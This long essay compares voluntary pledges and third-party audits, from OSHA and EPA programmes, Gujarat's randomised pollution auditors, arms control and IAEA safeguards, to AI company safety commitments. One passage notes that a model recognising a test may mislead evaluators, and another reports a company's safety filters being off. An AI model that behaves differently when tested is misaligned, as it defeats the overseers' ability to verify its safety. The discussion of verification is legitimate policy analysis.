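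The GAO recommended a policy for documenting what regional staff did after deaths and serious injuries, controls to make the regions follow the programme's rules, and goals for measuring the programme's performance. OSHA's acting head ordered changes in August 2009 (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). ISHN's *VPPs star dims in Obama administration* reported that the agency also announced a comprehensive evaluation of the VPP.

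OSHA carried out 23,531 inspections across American workplaces between April and September 2025, 20% fewer than in the same months of 2024, according to a letter that the law firm Haynes Boone summarises in *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement*. A company gains less from an exemption when an inspector is unlikely to visit anyway. The general decline also means that a drop in visits to VPP sites since 2024 would not by itself show that the programme had made OSHA more trusting.

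The EPA ran its own programme of official rewards, the National Environmental Performance Track, until 2009. According to Innes and Sam, its benefits included less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water discharge permits. Less frequent reporting can weaken outside checks even if inspectors visit as often as before. Where the reports are public, campaigners and academics also receive fewer of them. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions.

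### Companies that reported their own violations

The strongest evidence for lighter inspection comes from another EPA policy, the Audit Policy. A company that reports its own violation can have certain penalties reduced or waived if it commits to continued self-regulation (*Virtue or Else*, Stanford Social Innovation Review).

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated companies' reports of their own violations as a sign of effective self-policing, and moved enforcement resources away from those companies. This looks like the erosion of oversight that critics of voluntary programmes fear, but the companies that had reported violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve both their compliance with the law and their environmental performance. Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter enforcement "was warranted".

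An earlier version of the study, from 2008, shows that the average hid a difference between facilities with clean records and those with more troubled histories. Toffel and Short found that abnormal events that released toxic pollution became less common at facilities that had committed to self-policing, and that regulators reduced their scrutiny of these facilities. The evidence for both effects was strong among facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence of either among the others. Regulators therefore seem to have considered past inspections along with the companies' promises, and to have relaxed mainly where it was safe to do so.

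A self-report is also more informative than most pledges. The company admits to a particular violation, which an inspector can investigate, and it may still have to pay part of the penalty. A company could join Responsible Care just by promising to improve, without admitting any violation. Anthropic's disclosure that its biological weapons filters had been off on some platforms is closer to a self-report than its original promise to pause was, although there was no regulator to follow it up.

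In related work on hundreds of facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, Short found that companies kept their commitments to police themselves only under certain conditions, and that monitoring was more effective than warnings at getting them to do so. This limits how far regulators can apply the 2011 study. If companies behave better partly because they are monitored, an agency that stops monitoring them may lose the improvement that justified its trust.

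### When fewer inspections are justified

An agency is justified in inspecting some companies less often if those companies break the rules less and it keeps checking that this is still true. It becomes complacent when it treats membership of a voluntary programme as sufficient evidence of good conduct.

The agency's own results may not show the difference. Suppose it can make 100 visits a year to 200 plants, half of which belong to a voluntary programme, and that 20% of the non-members are breaking a rule. If only 5% of members are breaking it, splitting the visits evenly would catch 12.5 violations a year on average. Making all 100 visits to non-members would catch 20, so the agency should do that.

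Now suppose that careless companies joined for protection and 30% of members are breaking the rule. Splitting inspections evenly between members and non-members would catch 25 violations, but visiting only non-members would still catch 20. The agency would find those 20 however members behaved, and could take the figure as proof that its policy was working.

Ten visits a year to randomly chosen members would solve most of this problem. The agency would find about three violations a year if members were careless, but only one every two years if they were careful. If members were careful, the agency would catch 1.5 fewer violations a year than if it made those ten visits elsewhere. A programme that exempts its members from all routine visits gives up this evidence of whether they are careful, in return for catching slightly more violations elsewhere.

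The agency also has to act on what it finds. Innes and Sam discuss an older theory by the economist Winston Harrington, in which regulators can get good behaviour with low fines by being lenient with companies that have good records and concentrating on those with bad ones. A company behaves well because a violation would put it back in the group that gets more attention. OSHA weakened that incentive when it let sites with serious violations stay in the VPP.

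The European Union's AI Office faces a similar choice with the companies that signed its Code of Practice, because signatories can expect lighter supervision. The office has the power to evaluate models and could use it to test a few signatories' models at random each year. California has no routine inspections of AI developers, so a pledge there could weaken external verification only by making the state less likely to introduce inspections.

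## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

An agency with too few inspectors can make companies hire outside auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat did this in 1996, after farmers sued over factory waste in an irrigation canal and the High Court ordered yearly audits of polluting plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how well such audits worked. They ran the study with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, and 3ie helped fund it.

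The experiment tested how reliable auditors are when the companies they audit choose and pay them. It did not test voluntary pledges, because the law required these audits.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit team visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

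The system had safeguards on paper. Each team had to renew its certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

Few people trusted the audit results. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants that disclosed what they had paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees. Properly auditing a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

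The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the scheme because the board did nothing with the reports, but they lost. The court ruled in 2010 that the data must not "collect dust in the archives", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this kind of audit. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

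- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These second measurements are called backchecks.
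- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. Those plants' auditors did not know this might happen, so the comparison shows how they reported when they expected no check.

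### Readings just below the limit

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 84% of readings were within the legal limits, compared with 56% in the backchecks. The gap was wider for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler chimney. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while 59% were over it in the backchecks.

The limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If a plant emits 300, an auditor who reports 300 may lose the client, while one who reports 40 may make an official suspicious, because that is very low for an old boiler. A figure of 140 is legal and unlikely to draw attention. If many auditors reason this way, their reports will cluster just below 150, whatever the plants emit.

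The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is roughly 113 to 150 milligrams.

| | Auditors' readings | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

A cluster of readings just under the limit of 150 does not prove fraud by itself. Plants might spend just enough on filters to comply, or the government might have set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. In either case, a second measurement would also come out just under 150, but most of the backchecks did not. They found many plants far above the limit and more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors seem to have written down a figure near the limit even for clean plants, because inventing a number cost less than measuring.

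Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the backcheck would happen, so some may have run their pollution controls only for the audit. That could explain part of the gap between audit and backcheck readings under the old system, but not why the gap shrank under the new one, where plants also knew the audit dates.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Across all pollutants, the gap between auditors' reports and backchecks fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table suggests.

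In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more violations at plants that had not chosen it and were not paying it, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. Striking off a few bad auditors would therefore probably not have fixed the old system.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

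The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine, because those plants had histories of violations.

Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution much, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The way the board punished violations probably explains this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, so accurate information changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely to follow.

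The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which parts of the reform made the difference

Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately.

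The effect of paying auditors for accuracy is easier to isolate because the bonuses started a year after the rest of the new system. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under that system as they cleaned up, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

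Backchecks may also have worked by themselves. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client backchecked became more accurate at other plants under that system, presumably because they realised someone might check their work there too.

The economists doubt that any one part would have achieved much alone. An auditor who is paid more but not backchecked can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with occasional backchecks. A randomly assigned auditor cannot do the work properly if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling.

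### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it needed the High Court's consent and took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, and the plants pay a fixed amount. J-PAL's announcement at the time, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, also said that auditors' work would be double-checked.

Four years later, Gujarat had kept the parts that software could carry out but had not started the on-site backchecks, which would show whether those parts were working. 3ie found that officials were reading the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official explained that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have caused the delay.

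In 2022, India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, concluded that the purpose of the scheme "is defeated". Its *Other important issues*, a chapter of a report on Gujarat's air pollution, examined audit reports from 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019. Some of the auditors' air readings did not match those from the board's own inspections or from continuous monitors. Only six of the 26 reports estimated the total amount of pollution a unit emitted, and five of those estimates were incorrect. The board did not publish the audit reports.

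This does not show that the 2015 reform failed. The review does not state whether the auditors' readings were too low or too high, and it included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the plants in the experiment. But without backchecks, nobody can tell whether the auditors are still as truthful as they were in 2010.

Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but did not adopt them. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules call for random assignment, but an auditor's duties also include audits that a project's owner assigns, and it is unclear how these two provisions are meant to work together. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out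 that the rules do not address the conflict of interest that payment can create. The rules do bar auditors from having other financial ties to the companies they audit.

### Auditors in supply chains

Clothing, toy and electronics brands often require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and rely on private auditors to check the factories. In 2012, a few weeks after auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

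In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories, such as industry or location. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid. Several traits of the audit team also mattered:

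- Teams reported 4% fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before.
- Teams with better-trained auditors reported more. Seven extra training courses went with about one more violation.
- More experienced teams also reported more, but each additional year made less difference.
- All-female and mixed teams reported 6% and 7% more violations than all-male teams.

A graduate degree made no clear difference, and neither did arriving unannounced.

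These results are weaker evidence than Gujarat's, because the researchers did not randomly assign who paid and nobody repeated the audits. A team that reports more violations may be more accurate or just stricter. Managers at the audit company said they assigned staff mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that certain teams got the worst factories.

The 8% difference may be modest because the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid for an audit may have had little chance to look for a lenient auditor. If so, choosing the auditor may matter more than paying, but neither study tested the two separately.

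In the market for carbon offsets, where a company pays for emissions cuts elsewhere instead of making its own, project developers choose and pay their own auditors. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes a study by Coglianese and Giles of 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their climate benefits. Of the auditors still active in the market's largest registry, 64% had approved at least one of these projects. This suggests that the problem extends beyond a few bad firms, though the figure doesn't measure how often auditors are wrong, because the researchers started from known failures. Giles and Coglianese write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that over 80% of the credits issued might not reflect real reductions.

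Since 2019, South Korea has let a company choose its own financial auditor for six years, after which the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that the appointments were associated with better financial reporting, which they judged mainly by whether companies smoothed out their earnings. The system may also have made audits more expensive. Average audit fees for listed companies more than doubled in the years after 2017, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*, although new rules on minimum audit hours also contributed.

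### Which AI safety promises an outsider could measure twice

The White House accord lets AI companies hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did before 2015. But pollution is easier to check, because it has a legal limit and a second person can measure it again. Some AI safety promises are almost as easy to check. A second team could send a model the same dangerous requests and count how many its filters block, or use server records to check whether the filters were running on a given day. Checking those records might have exposed the gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms much sooner. An outsider could also confirm from records that a company ran its tests on schedule. Repeating a test of a model's abilities is less reliable, because a model that recognises the test may give both teams misleading results. Other promises require judgement, such as Anthropic's promise to explain why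 a model's benefits justify its remaining risks, or any promise to have "adequate" safeguards. Two honest auditors could disagree about those, so a backcheck could not easily tell a lenient auditor from one the company had persuaded. Keeping the company from choosing the auditor matters even more for these promises, because a second audit is less likely to reveal bias in the first.

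## Arms control promises without inspectors

Outside inspectors can check a promise only if they are given access. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made promises about nuclear tests and biological weapons without agreeing to admit inspectors. American critics feared that such promises would make the United States careless. Historians can now check whether that happened, because archives have opened and several people who worked on Soviet weapons have described their work.

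### The lulling effect and its critics

Critics argue that an arms control agreement relaxes voters in a democracy, who then stop supporting new weapons and a close watch on the other side. A dictatorship does not answer to voters, so it keeps building weapons. When President Reagan was considering arms treaties, the conservative editor Norman Podhoretz warned that they would bring "cutbacks by the democratic side and increases on the totalitarian side". Michael Krepon, who collected such warnings in Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014), considers them false alarms, but he spent much of his career promoting arms control. More recently, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) likewise argued that the United States had cut its stockpile and put off modernisation while Moscow developed better forces and evaded or broke its agreements.

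Henry Kissinger answered the critics while seeking support in Congress for the SALT I accords of 1972, which limited missiles and missile defences. He said the deepest question was "not whether we can trust the Soviets, but whether we can trust ourselves". He thought a country should not have to keep up tension with a rival just to pay for defences it needed anyway. That is a reasonable view of how a democracy should behave, but it is not evidence that Americans would have kept paying.

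Carnesale and Haass (1987), in *Superpower Arms Control*, used the record of past agreements to test whether they had lulled the United States into spending less on defence. Sean Lynn-Jones wrote the chapter on lulling and its opposite, a stimulating effect, in which an agreement spurs a country to do more than it otherwise would have. Foreign Affairs summed up the book's answer as "quite the contrary". The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which sponsored the book, had an interest in that answer. *Arms control agreements*, a statistical study, found some sign of a temporary lull, in which military spending stayed lower for about three years after a treaty before build-ups resumed.

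Both findings concern spending, so they are only indirect evidence about verification. The number of missiles a country buys doesn't determine how closely it watches its rival.

### The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons on 31 October 1958, as talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped too. The three governments had signed nothing and admitted no inspectors. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first.

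The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes growing pressure on both sides to test nuclear weapons. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it set off a bomb two days later. Kennedy and the British prime minister proposed an immediate halt to atmospheric tests. The Soviet negotiator at Geneva answered by reading out the 30 August statement, according to a chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. Kennedy ordered underground tests the next day.

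Americans disagreed about whether the testing moratorium had left them unprepared. In the Senate debate copied in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Foreign Relations Committee chairman William Fulbright defended the government's record. He pointed out that the weapons laboratories had added staff during the moratorium and that the United States had resumed testing within two weeks of the Soviets. But President Kennedy had told the public in March 1962 that large laboratories could not stay fully alert while they waited for another country to break an agreement.

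Both men had a point. When the United States resumed testing in September 1961, its first tests were underground, and its large atmospheric series did not begin until the following April. The country had kept its scientists but lost some of its readiness to run big tests, a milder form of what the critics feared.

The United States remained watchful during the testing moratorium. Scientists knew that they might miss small underground explosions, and in 1959 the Pentagon began Project Vela to improve detection. The project funded seismic research and satellites that could spot a nuclear flash. In *Letter from Rep. Holifield and Sen. Jackson to President Kennedy*, Holifield and Jackson (1962) wrote that their congressional committee on atomic energy had met twice within a week, once to review how well the country could detect tests and once to hear about plans for a ban.

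### The safeguards attached to the test ban

Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviets were offering two or three. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, also describes a domestic obstacle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, would not back a complete ban, and Kennedy believed the Senate would not approve one without their support.

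The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided both problems by banning nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from outside. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that allowing underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections.

The Chiefs still had doubts. Their formal statement of 12 August, which appears in a State Department list of documents, the Office of the Historian's *August 1963*, raised concerns but supported ratification. Their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, told senators that the most serious concern was "a euphoria in the West which will eventually reduce our vigilance". The Chiefs asked for four safeguards:

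- an extensive programme of underground tests
- strong weapons laboratories
- the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere quickly
- better means of detecting Soviet violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

On 9 September, as the Senate debate opened, Kennedy agreed to give Senate leaders written assurances, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate*. In his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), he promised to carry out underground tests vigorously and to expand the detection system as needed. The Senate approved the treaty later that month by 80 votes to 19.

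Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk that the safeguards resulted in more than 700 underground tests. He offers this as evidence against the lulling effect, and the United States plainly did not relax its weapons programme. But the critics could answer that the safeguards worked because people who shared their worry had demanded them. If nobody had warned of euphoria, the Senate might have approved the treaty without safeguards, and laboratories and detection might have lost funding in the next budget. The test ban therefore shows that lulling can be avoided, but it does not show that the worry was foolish.

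The safeguards also had a drawback. The National Security Archive argues that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. A critic in The New York Review of Books made the lulling argument from the opposite side, calling the treaty the outstanding example of a "theater of delusion" that reassured people who wanted disarmament while the arms race continued out of sight. The historian Paul Boyer later described a steep decline in American activism against nuclear weapons after 1963 and listed the treaty among the causes. The public may have been lulled even though the generals and senators were not. Some of the public's relief was justified, because the treaty removed radioactive fallout, the danger that had most alarmed ordinary people.

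### Watching without permission

The treaty gave neither side a right to visit the other, but a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the open ocean, which is how the United States had discovered the first Soviet bomb in 1949. Stations recorded pressure waves in the air and tremors in the ground. In August 1963, officials listed the tests that the planned system and an expanded version could detect and identify with a probability of 60–90%. The United States launched the first pair of Vela satellites that October, a week after the treaty came into force.

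These methods did not need to be perfect. Kennedy had argued to the Senate that whatever another country might gain from tests, even illegal ones, would not outweigh the treaty's benefits. A test too small to notice would probably teach the Soviets little they could not learn from legal underground tests, and a series large enough to change the balance of power would be much easier to detect.

The sensors also caught smaller problems. The treaty forbade underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. In January 1965, wind carried debris from a Soviet explosion out of the country. The United States detected it without being told by the Soviets and asked Moscow to explain.

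In the 1972 SALT I accords, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the satellites and sensors the other used for monitoring, which the text called "national technical means of verification". They did not let each other's inspectors in until a 1987 treaty on missiles. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, writes that good agreements have verification built on the assumption that the other side will not keep its word.

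Formal treaties may also last longer than informal promises. The superpowers made several matching gestures of restraint in 1963 and 1964, but Bunn (1990), in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, notes that only the test ban treaty was still in place 25 years later. He adds that unilateral steps are harder to confirm, because without agreed numbers observers may not know what to look for. When he wrote, the Soviets were unilaterally withdrawing troops from Europe, and outsiders could not tell exactly what they were doing with the troops' equipment.

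### A biological weapons ban without inspections

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, though no treaty required it. Burns's *Arms Control and Disarmament* counts limits that a country imposes on itself as a type of arms control. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle, and they did not want poorer countries to see germs as a cheap alternative to nuclear bombs.

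The government destroyed its stocks, with at least one exception. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church revealed that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a storeroom, against the president's orders. The committee could demand records and question officials in public, so Americans learned from their own legislature that their country's pledge had been breached.

The Soviets could not see inside American laboratories either, and the Americans did not convince them by keeping the pledge. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991.

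The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but allows work with dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes. The same fermenter can grow anthrax for a vaccine or a bomb, so an inspector would need to know what the staff intended as well as what they had made. The convention did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

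Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme at around the time they joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg and Zilinskas reconstructed its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) from documents and interviews with people who had worked in it. Much of it was inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including plague, smallpox and anthrax. The ban may have made the programme harder to detect, since it gave Soviet leaders a new reason to disguise military work as civilian industry.

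### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, and in March 1980 the US government publicly asked for an explanation.

The meat story was believable because people do catch anthrax from infected animals. But eating infected meat usually causes illness in the gut, while breathing in spores causes it in the chest. Hospital records and tissue samples could settle the matter, but the KGB had confiscated the records. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to renounce biological weapons, came to find the Soviet account plausible after Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988.

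Two local pathologists had meanwhile hidden tissue samples that later showed victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city. They interviewed victims' families and mapped where people had been in early April 1979. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow band stretching downwind from the military compound. Sheep and cows had died in villages farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

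President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak and that the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the convention. He banned further work, and Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites. The arrangement collapsed within a few years, and Western visitors never got into Russia's main military laboratories.

### Did the ban make Western governments less watchful?

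Some of the record suggests that the Biological Weapons Convention did not lull American officials. In September 1975, six months after it came into force, the *Boston Globe* reported that American satellites had spotted what might be germ weapons plants in the Soviet Union. The US government publicly asked about the Sverdlovsk outbreak less than a year after it happened. Officials were evidently still suspicious, but satellites could show them only tall chimneys and cold stores, which a vaccine factory might also have.

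Western governments eventually learned much of what they knew about the Soviet biological weapons program from insiders. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes in the program's Biopreparat network, defected to Britain and described the network. His account was far more useful than years of satellite photographs, but Western governments could not have counted on someone like him to defect.

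The lulling charge better fits what British and American leaders did next. They raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev in private and did not tell the public what they had learned, because they did not want to damage relations with him as the Cold War was ending. The leaders knew more than ever, but their silence kept journalists, legislators and scientists from pursuing the matter.

Poorly supported accusations also did harm. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviets of supplying toxin weapons for use in Southeast Asia, partly because of yellow spots found on leaves. Meselson and others argued that the spots were bee droppings, and many scientists came to agree. According to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the Reagan administration alleged 7, then 13, then 18 Soviet violations of arms agreements from 1984 to 1986, and a 1988 review rejected nearly all of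 them. After so many weak charges, sceptics had some reason to doubt the accusation about Sverdlovsk, although it was correct.

Secrecy therefore probably mattered more than complacency. The Soviets were working on biological weapons long before the convention, and Western agencies knew little about that work either. It is harder to say whether governments would have put more spies and analysts on the subject without a treaty. Nixon had closed the United States' own weapons programme, so over time the country had fewer people with first-hand knowledge of how one worked, but that would have happened without the convention.

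### The protocol that failed and the talks of 2026

In the 1990s, members of the convention began negotiating a binding protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch a determined cheater and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The first objection was serious because a weapons plant can easily pass for a vaccine factory. But officials who wait for inspections that could catch every cheater may never get any inspections at all.

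Diplomats returned to the subject in 2022, when the members set up a working group whose topics include verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the August session. The group works by consensus, and Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding", and India wanted any verification to treat all members equally.

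By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text. But the verification section mostly lists topics that future discussions might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). None of the text binds anyone until the group accepts the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, an Italian ambassador, warned that the process could implode if the group failed to agree. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

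The convention has still been worth having. CBW Events credits it with a major part in preventing biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. A ban can discourage countries only mildly interested in a weapon, even if it cannot expose a country determined to cheat.

### Why the test ban got more scrutiny

Nuclear tests released evidence that crossed borders, so the United States could check the Soviet promise not to test without Soviet cooperation. Soviet biological weapons work took place indoors, and the clearest evidence of it came from an accident and a defector.

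The test ban also had powerful opponents at home. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs, who could have swayed enough senators to defeat the treaty, used that power to demand more monitoring. The biological convention faced little such opposition. The military had already lost its biological weapons and did not much value them, and no one who objected had enough votes to force the addition of a safeguard. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in December 1974.

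Stronger opposition might have brought more money for intelligence on Soviet laboratories, but satellites still could not have detected anthrax. The test ban needed both seismometers to detect explosions and sceptics to press for the money to run them.

### Where companies differ from states

An AI company's competitors have much less power to watch it than the superpowers had to watch each other. They can test its models once it releases them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but they cannot legally break into its systems or recruit spies on its staff. They also have less at stake, because a company that misses a rival's broken safety promise may lose only some sales, while a superpower that missed a secret weapons programme risked destruction.

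Outsiders can observe some of what AI companies do, but not always the part that matters. Satellite photographs of a data centre, for example, can help analysts estimate its power use but cannot show whether the company is running safety tests inside or has switched off a filter.

In other respects companies are easier to check. Nobody could force the Soviet Union to admit an inspector, but a government can pass a law that gives inspectors access to a company, and a court can order the company to hand over documents. Employees can also leave for a competitor or speak to a regulator without fleeing the country, although they may risk their careers or a lawsuit. The superpowers relied on satellites and defectors partly because they had no legal authority over each other. A legislature that relies on an AI company's promise usually has that authority and has chosen not to use it.

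## Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

Inspectors achieve little if they use only part of their right to inspect. During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspected Iraq's main nuclear site twice a year. Iraq was secretly working towards a nuclear weapon at the time, partly at that same site.

### Counting what states had declared

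Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. This promise is legally binding, unlike an AI company's pledge, and the countries that make it must accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards.

Each country told the IAEA what nuclear material it had and where, and inspectors checked that the material was there. If a plant started the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, received 20 and shipped 30, it should have had 90 left. If inspectors could find only 80, the country had to explain the missing 10. This is a good way to catch a country that diverts material from its declared stock, but it cannot detect uranium that the country never declared.

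The diplomats who designed the nuclear safeguards system knew that a state could cheat by leaving things out of its declaration. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022), an article based on Trevor Findlay's book about the IAEA's culture, recounts that South Africa proposed limiting safeguards to declared material in the early 1970s, and that the proposal failed for this reason. Over the next two decades, however, inspectors came to work almost as if it had passed, checking whether declarations were correct but neglecting to ask whether they were complete.

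Jacques Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, attributed this to trust in treaty members. In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), he recalled an apparent conviction that they "would remain committed to their pledges", which left the IAEA with only their declarations to verify. This is unusually direct evidence that a promise narrowed outside checks, although Baute was writing with hindsight and had some reason to spread the blame beyond the agency.

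Findlay describes other causes too. Governments disliked intrusive inspections and were reluctant to share intelligence. The rules barred inspectors from using press reports to judge a country's compliance. Nobody had yet caught a member in a major deliberate violation, so the routine seemed justified.

### How inspectors found Iraq's programme

At Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992) estimates in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these took up little more than a quarter of the site. In an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, a speaker recalls that inspectors visited two or three facilities under heavy escort, and that earth banks 30 to 40 metres high hid what was behind them.

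In November 1990, a few months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that it had inspected Iraq and could account for all the material under safeguards, according to a British minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard 1990). The count was apparently right, but a year later the same minister conceded that Iraq had got around the safeguards even though the IAEA's reports had shown no significant diversion (Hansard 1991).

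In April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare all its nuclear material and facilities and to admit inspectors with far wider powers than before. Iraq at first denied having any material usable in weapons.

The first team arrived in May and soon located most of the declared uranium. It also found what its leader, Dimitri Perricos, called "a whole, new area of Tuwaitha" that safeguards inspectors had never visited. Perricos, quoted by the Washington Institute, said Iraq did most of its secret development work there. But bombs had wrecked the buildings, and the Iraqis had stripped out the equipment and apparently scattered debris to hide the evidence.

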